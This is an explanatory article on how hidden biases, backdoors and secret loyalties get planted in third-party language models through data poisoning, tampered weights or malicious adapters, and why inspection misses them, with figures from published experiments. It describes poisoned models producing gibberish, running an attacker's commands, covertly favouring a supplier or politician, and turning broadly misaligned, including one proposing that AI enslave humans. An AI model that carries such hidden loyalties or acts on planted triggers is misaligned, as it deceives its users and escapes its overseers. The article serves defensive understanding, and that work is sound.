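# Hidden biases and backdoors in third-party machine-learning models: how they are planted and why inspection can miss them

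## Models built from other people's parts, and what can be hidden in them

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples, so nobody writes the rules it follows. Someone involved in the training can therefore secretly give it a behaviour of their choosing. The best-studied example is the backdoor. A model with a backdoor works normally until a certain word, pattern or situation appears in its input, and then produces the output chosen by whoever planted the backdoor. Researchers have been building and looking for backdoors since 2017, at first in programs that label images and now mostly in large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents.

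Nearly everyone who uses machine learning uses models from outside, and so has reason to care about what may be hidden in them. Training a large model from scratch costs more than most organisations can spend, so they adapt an existing one. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) observe in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, that such organisations often have little or no view of the original training data. To learn about a model's past, they must rely on what the supplier tells them or work it out from the finished model.

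### What a model consists of

A neural network, the type of model at issue here, is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies it by a grid of fixed numbers, adds some more fixed numbers and passes the result through a simple function. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, the paper that opened research on backdoors, write the step like this:

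*aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)*

Here *aᵢ* is the list of numbers that layer *i* produces, called activations, which change with every input. The numbers *wᵢ* and *bᵢ* do not change once training ends, and people usually call all of them weights. A language model of ordinary size has billions of weights.

A training program sets a network's weights by running an example through the network, measuring how far the output is from the desired one, adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the difference, and repeating the process with the next example. If thousands of photographs of stop signs are labelled "stop", the weights move towards values that produce that label. If a few more photographs show a stop sign with a sticker on it and are labelled "speed limit", the weights adjust to fit those too. Planting a behaviour by adding or altering training examples is called data poisoning, and it uses the same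 arithmetic as honest training.

A backdoor in ordinary software is a passage of code. Even if it is well disguised, a reviewer who finds the right line can read that it checks for a password and skips the login, and a tool that compares two versions of the program will mark the line as new. A model's weights can't be read this way, because a single weight usually has no meaning a person could describe and contributes to many different outputs. Comparing the weights with last month's doesn't reveal much either, since legitimate further training also changes them. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with AI systems, notes that security tools can flag a changed piece of code, while poisoned data becomes part of the model's learned behaviour and leaves no obvious trace.

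### From base model to purchasing assistant

Suppose a hospital group wants an AI assistant that reads suppliers' offers and recommends one. A software firm sells such an assistant, which it built partly from other people's components.

The product begins as a base model, which is a model that a later developer trains further. A large company trained it on text and code from the web. Anyone who can put text where that company collects it can have some influence on the model, with fewer planted examples than one might guess. The company's own staff and anyone who breaks into its systems can also influence it.

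Next, a volunteer compresses the model so that it runs on cheaper hardware, a step called quantisation, and uploads the smaller copy to a public site. The volunteer can change the weights directly. The software firm downloads this copy and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples. Here the examples are thousands of procurement conversations, some of which the firm bought from a contractor. Both the contractor and the firm's employees can plant examples in this set. If the firm trains the model on a rented cloud service, the operator of that service could also tamper with the model.

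To help the model handle medical equipment, the firm adds an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour without replacing it. The firm found the adapter on the same public site. A survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, treats malicious adapters as a separate route of attack, because the publisher needs no access to anybody's training and only needs other people to download the file and attach it.

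Finally, the firm puts everything on a hosting platform, writes standing instructions for the assistant and installs a classifier, a smaller model, also made by someone else, that blocks improper replies. Hosting brings its own risks. Reese and colleagues report that researchers at the security company Wiz reached customers' private material on the AI platform of SAP, a business software company, and found weak separation between customers at Hugging Face, the largest public site for models. They also cite press reports that an intern at ByteDance sabotaged the training of a model. "Component" here means any trained part that comes from someone else, whether a base model, fine-tuned model, adapter or classifier.

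At the end of the chain, the hospital's buyers see a text box and a recommendation. The hospital's IT department may get the weight files, which it can open, or only a connection to the firm's server. There may also be a model card, a document in which the publisher describes the model's origin, uses and limits. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that 67% had a card. The shortest card had 11 characters. Cards also tended to get shorter, and to rely more on templates and automatically generated text, as models passed from one developer to the next.

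The chain in this example is not unusually long. Laufer and colleagues traced the descendants of one IBM language model, Granite 3.1, and found 146 of them across five generations. Eighteen were derived directly from IBM's model, and the other 128 all descend from just two of those eighteen, both fine-tuned versions. Anyone who had tampered with either of the two might have reached dozens of later developers who thought they were using a model from IBM. The tree includes only the links that uploaders declared.

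One model descends from another, in the sense used here, if it takes over the other's weights and then undergoes more training, quantisation or merging with a further model. This is how Longpre and colleagues define a derived model in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). Borrowing only the design or the code does not count, which suits this subject because trained-in behaviour is copied along with the weights. Public model repositories on Hugging Face rose from 2.43 million in January 2026 to 2.96 million in August, according to theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives*. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) said that individuals and small groups who compress, adapt and redistribute base models steer a meaningful part of what typical users can run. Constellation Research quotes figures from the site's next report showing that, by the summer,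 Alibaba's Qwen models had 151,448 derivatives and the third-largest source of derivatives on the site was Unsloth, a community account that republishes other developers' models in compressed form.

### The street-sign experiment

Gu and colleagues asked whether a user's ordinary acceptance test would detect a model that had been tampered with. In their scenario, the user sends a network design and training pictures to an outside trainer, who returns the weights. The user then tests the network on pictures kept aside and accepts it if it is accurate enough. The trainer may not alter the design, and the user would immediately see a separate network added to detect the trigger. The original network's weights must therefore both classify ordinary pictures accurately and respond to the trigger.

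Their main test used 8,612 pictures of American road signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They poisoned the training set with mislabeled pictures of signs that had a sticker on them. The sticker was the trigger, the term for whatever activates a backdoor. They tried three different stickers, each about the size of a Post-it note. The figures below are percentages.

| Network | Correct on ordinary signs (average) | Correct on ordinary speed-limit signs | Stickered stop signs read as speed limits |
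|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0 | 88.3 | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Bomb | 87.1 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Flower | 90.2 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

On the average, which is what the user checks, the flower network actually beats the honest one. The user's own pictures contain no stickers, so no amount of testing on them would bring out the other behaviour. The researchers then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They took the note down afterwards.)

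The averages hide some damage. The network with the bomb trigger classified ordinary speed-limit signs correctly twelve percentage points less often than the honestly trained network. A buyer who could compare the two might have questioned the difference, but a buyer who already had the honestly trained network would not have needed the outside trainer.

In the second half of the experiment, an imaginary Swedish developer downloads the backdoored American network and adapts it to Swedish signs, which come in five classes. Following common practice at the time, the developer keeps the early layers, which pick out shapes and colours, and retrains only the last three on Swedish pictures without stickers. On ordinary Swedish signs, the adapted network scored 74.9%, slightly better than the 72.7% of a network adapted from a clean original. With the sticker on the signs, its accuracy fell by about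 13 points to 61.6%, while the other network's fell by 2.5 points to 70.2%.

The paper's abstract gives a larger drop, 25%, for a version in which the researchers deliberately amplified the backdoor before handing over the network. That version scored 68.3% on clean signs and 45.1% on stickered ones. Even the smaller drop shows that a backdoor can persist when a network is retrained for a new task. It is poor evidence about thorough retraining, though, because the developer did not change the layers that detect the sticker.

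In the last of the early layers, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons (single positions in a layer's list of activations) that became active only when a sticker was present. They found them by averaging the activations separately for clean and stickered pictures, then subtracting one average from the other. An inspector who doesn't know that stickers matter cannot calculate the average for stickered pictures. Much of the later work on looking inside models is an attempt to get around this problem.

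Gu and colleagues also looked at how people obtained models in 2017. The most popular source was the Caffe Model Zoo, a wiki page listing 39 models. Twenty-two linked entries gave no checksum, a short code computed from a file that changes if the file does. One well-liked entry had a checksum that did not match its download. They guessed that the owner had simply updated the file and forgotten to change the checksum, but none of the 24 comments below the entry mentioned the mismatch.

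Those early networks were small and could give only a handful of answers, and the trigger was a patch of colour. A language model can produce any text, and according to Li and colleagues, the triggers in published research have grown from single words to long templates, themes and cues that carry over from one language to another. The basic observation from BadNets still holds: good results on ordinary inputs don't show how a model will behave on inputs the tester did not think to try.

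It is less clear whether anyone has used this outside a laboratory. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are not currently being found in real-world use, and that running TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories revealed no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. That result is only as reliable as the detectors. Banerjee and Aarne count at least one real case, from 2025, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, acting alone to make a point, seeded public code repositories with text that later let users get around the safety training of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

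### Three ways to favour one supplier

A hidden behaviour is one that someone deliberately trained into a model without telling its users. The hospital's purchasing assistant can illustrate the main kinds if we suppose that someone along the chain wants it to favour a supplier called Arden.

The simplest form of tampering is a hidden bias, an undisclosed tilt for or against something. Between two equally good offers, an unbiased assistant would pick Arden's half the time, but this one picks it 55 times in 100, with no code word involved. Banerjee and Aarne, who have political slant in mind, regard bias as the least worrying form of tampering because standard evaluations find it fairly easily. That is plausible for a slant on a topic everybody tests, but less so for a small preference about surgical gloves. Over 100 evenly matched pairs of offers, an unbiased assistant's count would typically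 vary by about five either way through chance, so 55 would not stand out. A tester would need well over a thousand trials to be confident of the bias, and a reason to run them on Arden in the first place.

With a backdoor, the assistant is entirely fair until a trigger appears. Arden's sales staff might put an odd product code in their offers, and the assistant would recommend Arden whenever the code was present, whatever the price. The code has to be rare, because ordinary use would expose the pattern if it were common. *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), from IARPA, the agency that ran TrojAI, makes the same point about triggers in general. Its example is a system for telling soldiers from civilians that treats anyone with a particular military patch as a civilian. A trigger can thus be a natural object, provided the attacker controls when it appears.

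A secret loyalty is broader than a standard backdoor. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines it as an undisclosed, intentionally caused orientation in a model towards advancing the interests of a specific actor, called the principal. Here the principal is Arden. The loyal assistant might recommend Arden's offer, leave a rival's discount out of a summary, and draft a tender whose specifications only Arden's product meets, without having been trained on any of those acts. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that the attacker in a standard backdoor chooses both the trigger and the response in advance, whereas the attacker who plants a secret loyalty supplies a goal, and the model uses its general abilities to work out when and how to pursue it. An inspector looking for one trigger and one response may therefore miss the loyalty.

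These differ in degree more than in kind. The research agenda places loyalties along two dimensions, how wide a range of situations triggers them and how much freedom of action they involve. A code word that leads to one fixed recommendation is at the low end of both, and an assistant that works for Arden by any available means in every conversation is at the high end of both. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built language models that fall in between. These models encourage a user towards extreme acts in favour of one politician, but only if the user already shows extreme views that would benefit that politician. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time still lacked the abilities for a loyalty at the high end of both dimensions, but expected that this might change soon.

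All these definitions include intention, which is the part that inspection is worst at establishing. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The company called this unintended. If so, it was not a secret loyalty as defined above, but users got the same answers they would have got if it had been intended. Models also pick up trigger-like weaknesses by accident, which Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. If every cow in a network's training images stands on grass, the network may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker who discovers this shortcut can exploit it without planting anything.

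### How researchers score attacks and detectors

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. For the yellow-square network it was 90.3%. In Lamerton and Roger's models, the behaviour appeared in about 70% of 200 test conversations that met the condition, at each of three model sizes, while a simple fixed-trigger backdoor they trained for comparison reached nearly 100%. The AI judge used to count these cases made five errors when checked against 50 hand-labelled conversations, all false positives, so the true rate is probably somewhat below 70%. A success rate also needs a baseline. If the assistant recommends Arden in 60% of requests with the code word, the backdoor is weak if the rate without the code word is 50%, but strong if it is 5%.

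Test models, such as Lamerton and Roger's, are models that researchers give a known hidden behaviour so they can try out detection methods. A reference model is one the inspector believes to be clean and compares with the suspect model.

Inspection can be black-box or white-box. In black-box inspection, the inspector sees only the model's inputs and outputs. The hospital is limited to this if it can reach the model only through the firm's server. In white-box inspection, the inspector also sees the weights and activations, and so needs the model's files or a supplier willing to give access to them.

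Many detectors produce a suspicion score rather than a yes-or-no verdict. The usual way to grade them is by ROC-AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Suppose a detector gives three backdoored models scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four clean models scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The backdoored model scoring 0.9 outranks all four clean models, and the other two outrank three each. The detector therefore ranks ten of the twelve possible pairs correctly, for a ROC-AUC of about 0.83. A perfect detector scores 1.0, and random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

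A buyer needs more than a ranking and has to choose a score at which to reject a model. At a cut-off of 0.5, this detector catches two of the three backdoored models and wrongly rejects one of the four clean ones. ROC-AUC also doesn't reflect how rare backdoors are. If one in a thousand models on a public site had a backdoor and the error rates stayed the same, then among 3,000 downloads the detector would flag two of the three backdoored models and about 750 clean ones.

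## How little training it takes to plant a hidden behaviour

Several outsiders had a chance to influence the training of the hospital's purchasing assistant, from the contractor who sold conversations to a stranger who wrote web pages. The behaviours they could plant depend on how many training examples each one takes. A simple behaviour takes very few, and the number hardly rises with the size of the model. Subtler behaviours seem to take far more, though the evidence on them is more limited.

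### Two hundred and fifty documents

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web. Until 2025, researchers studying poisoning at this stage usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the collection, such as 0.1%. Large models looked fairly safe under that assumption, because 0.1% of their data is more text than an outsider could plausibly add.

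Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (another word for weights) from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the training data. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for efficient training, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They repeated every combination three times, producing 72 models, each trained on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens.

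The researchers trained the model to produce gibberish after a trigger, a crude behaviour they chose partly because they could measure it during pretraining. They measured it by perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict, and treated a rise of 50 as the point where the text was noticeably broken.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The largest models were trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no real difference to the attack's success.

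The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that is 0.00016% of the training data, or about one token in 620,000. For the 600-million-parameter model, it is 0.0035% of the standard run of 12 billion tokens and 0.007% of the shortest run of 6 billion. From the smallest model to the largest, each trained on its standard amount of data, the share needed fell by a factor of about 22 while the number of documents stayed the same.

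In a second experiment, the team planted a different behaviour, switching from English to German when a trigger appeared. They continued the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on data that included examples of this switch. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Training programs adjust a model's weights after each batch of examples, and when a batch held many poisoned examples, the model needed more of them in total. The researchers suspect that the number of separate adjustments matters as well as the number of examples, but they did not confirm this.

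The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger came with them. For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack success rate barely changed when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They saw the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public service. If this holds for procurement conversations, the software firm could not protect itself by buying a hundred times more data from honest contractors, because the dishonest contractor's poisoned examples would work about as well as before.

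Writing 250 documents is easier than getting them into somebody's training data, because developers discard most of what they collect. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated one route, inserting comments under web pages. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled carried comments, 72% of inserted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the quality filters of an open data set. Together, these rates imply that about 0.13% of attempts would succeed, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to land 250 documents. The researchers consider this feasible with automated commenting. Other developers filter differently, so the figure could be well off for any particular model.

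### Why the other answers hardly change

A model can learn a hidden behaviour while keeping the normal behaviour that conceals it. Suppose the firm's fine-tuning set has 10,000 conversations, and 250 of them contain Arden's odd product code and recommend Arden whatever the price. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total error over all 10,000. A model that always recommended Arden would match the 250 but get many of the others wrong, while a model that ignored the code would match the others but get many of the 250 wrong. The total error is lowest when the model recommends Arden if the code is present and judges fairly if it is absent, so training moves the weights towards the behaviour the attacker wants.

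In symbols, if *ε* is the poisoned share of the data, training minimises

*L = (1 − ε) L_clean + ε L_poison*

where *L_clean* and *L_poison* are the average errors on the clean and the poisoned examples. The two terms would compete if they asked for different answers to the same input. They hardly compete here, because the code never occurs in the 9,750 clean conversations. If the weights come to link the code with Arden, no clean example registers an error, and so no clean example pushes the link back out. Rare inputs leave spare room in this sense.

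The same reasoning may explain why Souly and colleagues found that planting a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned examples, not on their percentage of the training data as others had expected. The model learns little about what the trigger does from extra clean text that doesn't contain it. This can't be the whole explanation, because further training on clean text slowly weakened the English-to-German backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the poisoned examples had been arranged.

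How much should the clean answers suffer? Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, worked this out for bad data in general, without a trigger. Training on clean data ends near the bottom of a valley, where error is lowest and the ground is flat. Mixing in a small share *ε* of bad data moves the weights a distance proportional to *ε*. Because the ground is flat there, the error on clean data rises only with the square of that distance:

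*change in weights ≈ −ε H⁻¹g*

*rise in clean error ≈ ½ ε² gᵀH⁻¹GH⁻¹g*

Here *g* is the difference between the slopes of the poisoned and clean errors at the bottom of the valley, *H* describes how sharply the training error curves there, and *G* does the same for the error on test data. If one example in a thousand is bad, *ε²* is one in a million. In the researchers' own training runs, however, damage did not grow with the square of *ε*. It followed a fractional power that changed with model size and training time, and most of the paper is an attempt to explain why. The formula is therefore a reason to expect little damage from a tiny share of bad examples, but it can't be used to calculate the damage to a real model.

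A backdoored model can behave almost exactly like the original in ordinary use. Souly and colleagues ran eight standard tests on a poisoned Pythia, and its accuracy was within one percentage point of the original's on all of them and slightly higher on four. Lamerton and Roger, whose models favour one politician, compared the probabilities that the original and altered models gave to each next token in ordinary conversations. They had penalised departures from the original during training, and the remaining divergence was below 0.006 nats per token. This means the altered model gave the original's likely next tokens probabilities about half a percent lower on average, a difference that a user would not notice in conversation.

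Making a backdoor precise takes more training than making it work. The simple backdoor that Lamerton and Roger trained for comparison answered one odd sentence with a declaration of love for the politician. After 896 training examples it did so every time. But at around 1,000 examples it also made the declaration on 21% of inputs without the trigger, and that rate did not fall to 1% until about 16,000. In Pythia, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes worked too, just after the poisoning. More training on clean text soon corrected this, while the backdoor faded much more slowly. An inspector therefore has some chance of setting off a backdoor by accident soon after it is planted, but that chance shrinks as further training makes the backdoor more precise.

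### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also produce behaviour that appears nowhere in the training examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code for over 80% of new requests. It also gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, for instance proposing that AI should enslave humans or offering illegal advice.

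To measure this, the researchers repeatedly asked the model eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model scored the answers for harm, and the researchers excluded incoherent ones. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers, meaning harmful ones contrary to its developer's intentions, 20% of the time, while the original never did. The rate was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1, and the effect nearly vanished in weaker models. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

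Three comparisons narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training a model simply to comply with harmful requests. Most tellingly, the same insecure code had no such effect when the user in the training examples had asked for it, say for a class on security. Betley and colleagues suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers spreads beyond code. Code that quietly endangers the person who asked for it fits a character who would also give bad advice on other subjects, and adjusting the weights slightly towards that character may be easier than learning an isolated habit. The researchers regard the mechanism as unsettled, although several groups have found directions in a model's activations that strengthen or weaken the effect.

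A second experiment by Betley and colleagues is more worrying for someone inspecting training data. They fine-tuned models on almost 15,000 number sequences written by a model that had been told to be evil, after removing those instructions from the data. Many of the sequences contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The fine-tuned models were again misaligned, most strongly when the test questions had the same format as the training data, so a buyer who asked questions in another format would see less misalignment. The team also produced models that were misaligned only when a trigger was present.

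*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, a December 2025 paper by an overlapping team, goes further. According to its abstract, quoted in *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) on the security blog Schneier on Security, the researchers fine-tuned one model to give outdated names for bird species. It then behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century, citing the electric telegraph as a recent invention. To train another model, they wrote 90 questions and answers matching details of Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. Each was harmless, and together they did not uniquely identify him, but the model still took on his persona and became broadly misaligned.

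The same paper introduces what it calls an inductive backdoor. The researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the reformed robot in the film *Terminator 2*. When told that it was 1984, the year the first film came out, the model adopted the murderous goals of the robot in that film. Neither the murderous goals nor the trigger appeared in the fine-tuning data. The model already knew the films from pretraining, and fine-tuning only trained it to act as the character. A reviewer who read every training example would find nothing malicious to remove. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* shows that, in some settings, even meaningless-looking lists of numbers can pass a trait to a model trained on them.

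A broad change in behaviour after narrow training isn't a reliable sign of sabotage, either. In tests for their survey of fine-tuning, Li and colleagues found that entirely benign examples can weaken a model's safety training. An inspector who notices such a change has found a problem, but can't tell from the change alone whether someone caused it deliberately.

How far a behaviour spreads is partly predictable. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice on one subject and counted unsafe answers on others. Under many different training settings, the two rates fell close to a single line:

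*Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject)*

The function *Φ⁻¹* turns a percentage into a number of standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The constants *α* and *β* depend on the pair of subjects. If, hypothetically, *α* were −1 and *β* were 0.6, a model that gave unsafe answers to half of all medical questions would also give them to 16% of questions about home repairs. If the medical rate rose to 84%, the home-repair rate would rise to about 34%.

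An inspector can use this, because a strongly planted bad habit in one area should show up in others where it is easier to test. The clue is not dependable, because when the team used the line from four models to predict the fifth, the typical fit for unsafe advice was only moderate (a median R² of 0.67, where 1 is perfect). They could also reduce the spread considerably by training only the last few layers of the network. They wanted to make honest fine-tuning safer, but the same restriction would make a planted behaviour show up less in other areas.

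Dilution also affects emergent misalignment differently from a backdoor. Betley and colleagues report that in one follow-up study, the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure, a far larger share than the backdoor's one token in 620,000. The trigger probably explains the difference. Without one, secure and insecure answers to the same kind of request push the weights in opposite directions, so enough secure examples can cancel the effect of the insecure ones. A trigger separates the poisoned examples from the clean ones, so the clean ones do little to counteract them. If so, the firm's honest conversations might well offset a general tilt towards Arden but do almost nothing against one triggered by a code word.

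### What a more complex behaviour costs

The declaration of love took fewer than 900 examples. The conditional loyalty that Lamerton and Roger were mainly interested in took about 60,000 synthetic conversations, trained in the same way, to reach its success rate of about 70%. Neither the trigger nor the response could be a fixed phrase, because the model had to judge what a user's views implied and word its reply to suit the conversation.

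Much of that data taught the model when to hold back, because a behaviour that depends on meaning has no sharp boundary and examples have to mark it. In these conversations the user was either not extreme or was extreme in favour of a different politician, and the model refused. When the researchers left such conversations out, the 7-billion-parameter model encouraged harmful acts in 22% of cases where the condition was absent, up from 1.5%. When the user favoured the wrong politician, the rate rose from zero to 19%.

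Sixty thousand is one team's figure for one behaviour, and other data might do it with fewer. Diluting the planted examples with ordinary data doesn't appear to raise the number needed by much. Lamerton and Roger held the number of times the model saw a planted example at about 48,000 and kept adding ordinary conversation, so that the planted share fell from 12.5% to 6.25% and then to about 3.1%. At those shares, the loyalty appeared in 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5% of matching conversations, which shows no clear trend given the sampling error. The number of planted examples needed may therefore stay nearly constant for behaviours other than gibberish too, though at a much higher level.

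Even a simple trigger can be hard to plant well. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) tested four kinds of trigger, including a random code and a date in 2031, and concluded that plain fine-tuning may not turn an arbitrary trigger into an effective backdoor. Adding another term to the training objective kept the misbehaviour confined to cases where the trigger was present.

The closest that pretraining poisoning has come so far to planting a complex behaviour is making a model run an attacker's command. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, built small agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. They trained each model from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then trained it further on clean data in several stages. In the most successful version, the trigger was an ordinary folder name containing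 a particular company's name, which could occur on the victim's machine without the attacker's help. The largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts. When the trigger was a rare string planted in text that the agent read, the figure was 10.5%.

These numbers came from training on about half a million short documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500, the rare trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. That is well above the 0% they saw without a trigger, but far less reliable than the effect of 250 documents in the gibberish experiment.

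| Planted behaviour | Stage and largest model | Examples used | How often it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Pretraining, 13 billion parameters | 250 documents | Reliably, at every size |
| Declaration of love after a set sentence | Fine-tuning, 7 billion | Under 900 | 100% of triggered inputs |
| Encouragement of extreme acts for one politician | Fine-tuning, 32 billion | About 60,000, including examples of holding back | About 70% of matching conversations |
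| Running an attacker's command | Pretraining, then clean fine-tuning, 4 billion | About 500,000 short documents | 92.7% of prompts, within 32 tries |

Only the middle two rows are a fair comparison, because the same people trained both behaviours with the same method. The first and last rows differ in more than the behaviour. Hu and colleagues' backdoor had to survive all the training that turns a raw model into an agent, and Souly and colleagues found in a supplementary experiment that their own pretraining backdoors did not survive comparable training.

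In the agent experiment, the backdoor hardly showed straight after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the format in which users and agents exchange messages. It emerged once the model learned that format through fine-tuning on clean data. A developer who checks components one at a time could therefore test a base model, find nothing, and then make the backdoor usable through ordinary, clean fine-tuning.

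Graf and colleagues planted a plain commercial preference during pretraining, with no trigger. They used three pairs of rivals (Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna) and checked which of two otherwise identical statements a model assigned the higher probability. In a model of 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the tokens raised the preference for the chosen brand from 52.5% to 71.5%, and poisoning 0.001% raised it to 63.7%. Clean fine-tuning removed most of this effect, leaving the model with 0.1% poisoning 2.6 points above its clean counterpart. Even this gap may be partly noise, since in the next smaller model a hundred times more poison left a smaller effect.

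The hospital would find it hard to detect a tilt of two or three points, for the same reasons that 55 picks in 100 were inconclusive. Such a tilt would also be worth very little to Arden on any one purchase, though perhaps more across every hospital that used the product.

### Crude behaviours and small models

Someone selling surgical gloves has no use for a model that produces gibberish on command, and the misaligned models in Betley and colleagues' experiments are openly malicious. Results like these may not apply to a competent attacker with a subtle aim. Betley and colleagues caution that their test questions may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice.

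The objection applies most strongly to the figure of 250 documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that this result makes the poisoning of training data more plausible but does not prove that so few documents could install a complex scheme for stealing data. Souly and colleagues likewise leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data, and the later work suggests that they do. The evidence therefore does not show that 250 documents are enough to give a model a secret loyalty.

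The objection is less convincing as a reason to relax. Researchers often pick crude behaviours because they are easy to count, but an attacker doesn't need to count them. A fixed trigger with a fixed response can also do serious damage if the response is a command that gives the attacker control of a computer, or a recommendation worth millions. And 60,000 examples is a lot for a stranger posting on the web, but not for a company that fine-tunes and publishes its own model, or for an employee with access to its training data. For them, the cost of planting a complex behaviour is mostly that of generating text with another model.

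Published attacks do not always work on other models. Li and colleagues tested attacks that edit weights directly and had worked on earlier models, and found that they lost much of their effect on recent open ones. They also found that a backdoor planted in one language did not transfer to other languages at all in models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, although others had reported almost perfect transfer in larger models. An inspector therefore cannot assume that a published attack would work on the model being inspected, or that a larger model is safe because a smaller one from the same family passed a test.

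The effect of model size is the least settled part. Size made little difference in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. Hu and colleagues saw their backdoor strengthen with size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues saw the opposite after fine-tuning, with their smallest model keeping about 40% of the planted preference and their two largest keeping under 15%. These findings need not conflict. Clean fine-tuning seldom affects how a model responds to an odd trigger, but it may well change how the model talks about well-known companies. Larger models may be better at learning both the planted behaviour and what clean fine-tuning teaches. Nobody has tested this explanation.

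The largest model trained in any of the three pretraining studies has 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current models. Leading developers also use much more data, filter it in ways they don't publish, and add later stages of training that the experiments left out. Hu and colleagues expect the largest models to be at least as vulnerable, but they are extrapolating from models of 4 billion parameters or fewer. Fine-tuning experiments have used more capable models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were leading commercial products in their day, and the stronger model was more affected. For pretraining, it is still unknown whether an outsider could plant anything more flexible than a memorised string and have it last until the product ships.

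## Checking the training data and the record of how a model was made

Before running a model, a buyer can ask for evidence of its origins. This evidence comes in four forms, which support different conclusions.

| Evidence | What it establishes if it checks out | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hash or signature | This is the file that a named publisher released | The publisher, or someone further up the chain, tampered with the model |
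| Bill of materials | The maker states that these components and data went in | The statement is false, vague or incomplete |
| The training data | These examples show no visible sign of poisoning | The maker used other data as well, or the poison has no visible sign |
| Replayable training log | This data and code, from this starting point, gave these weights | The data, the code or the starting point is the source of the hidden behaviour |

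The hospital is unlikely to get even the first two for every component of its purchasing assistant. The software firm has the third for its own fine-tuning because it bought the conversations. Replayable logs are still mostly a research subject.

### Is this the published file?

A hash is a checksum, like those in the Caffe Model Zoo, but designed so that nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. If the hash of the hospital's copy of a model matches the one the publisher announced, the hospital has the publisher's file. An intruder who can replace the file may be able to replace the announced hash too, so a publisher can also sign the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

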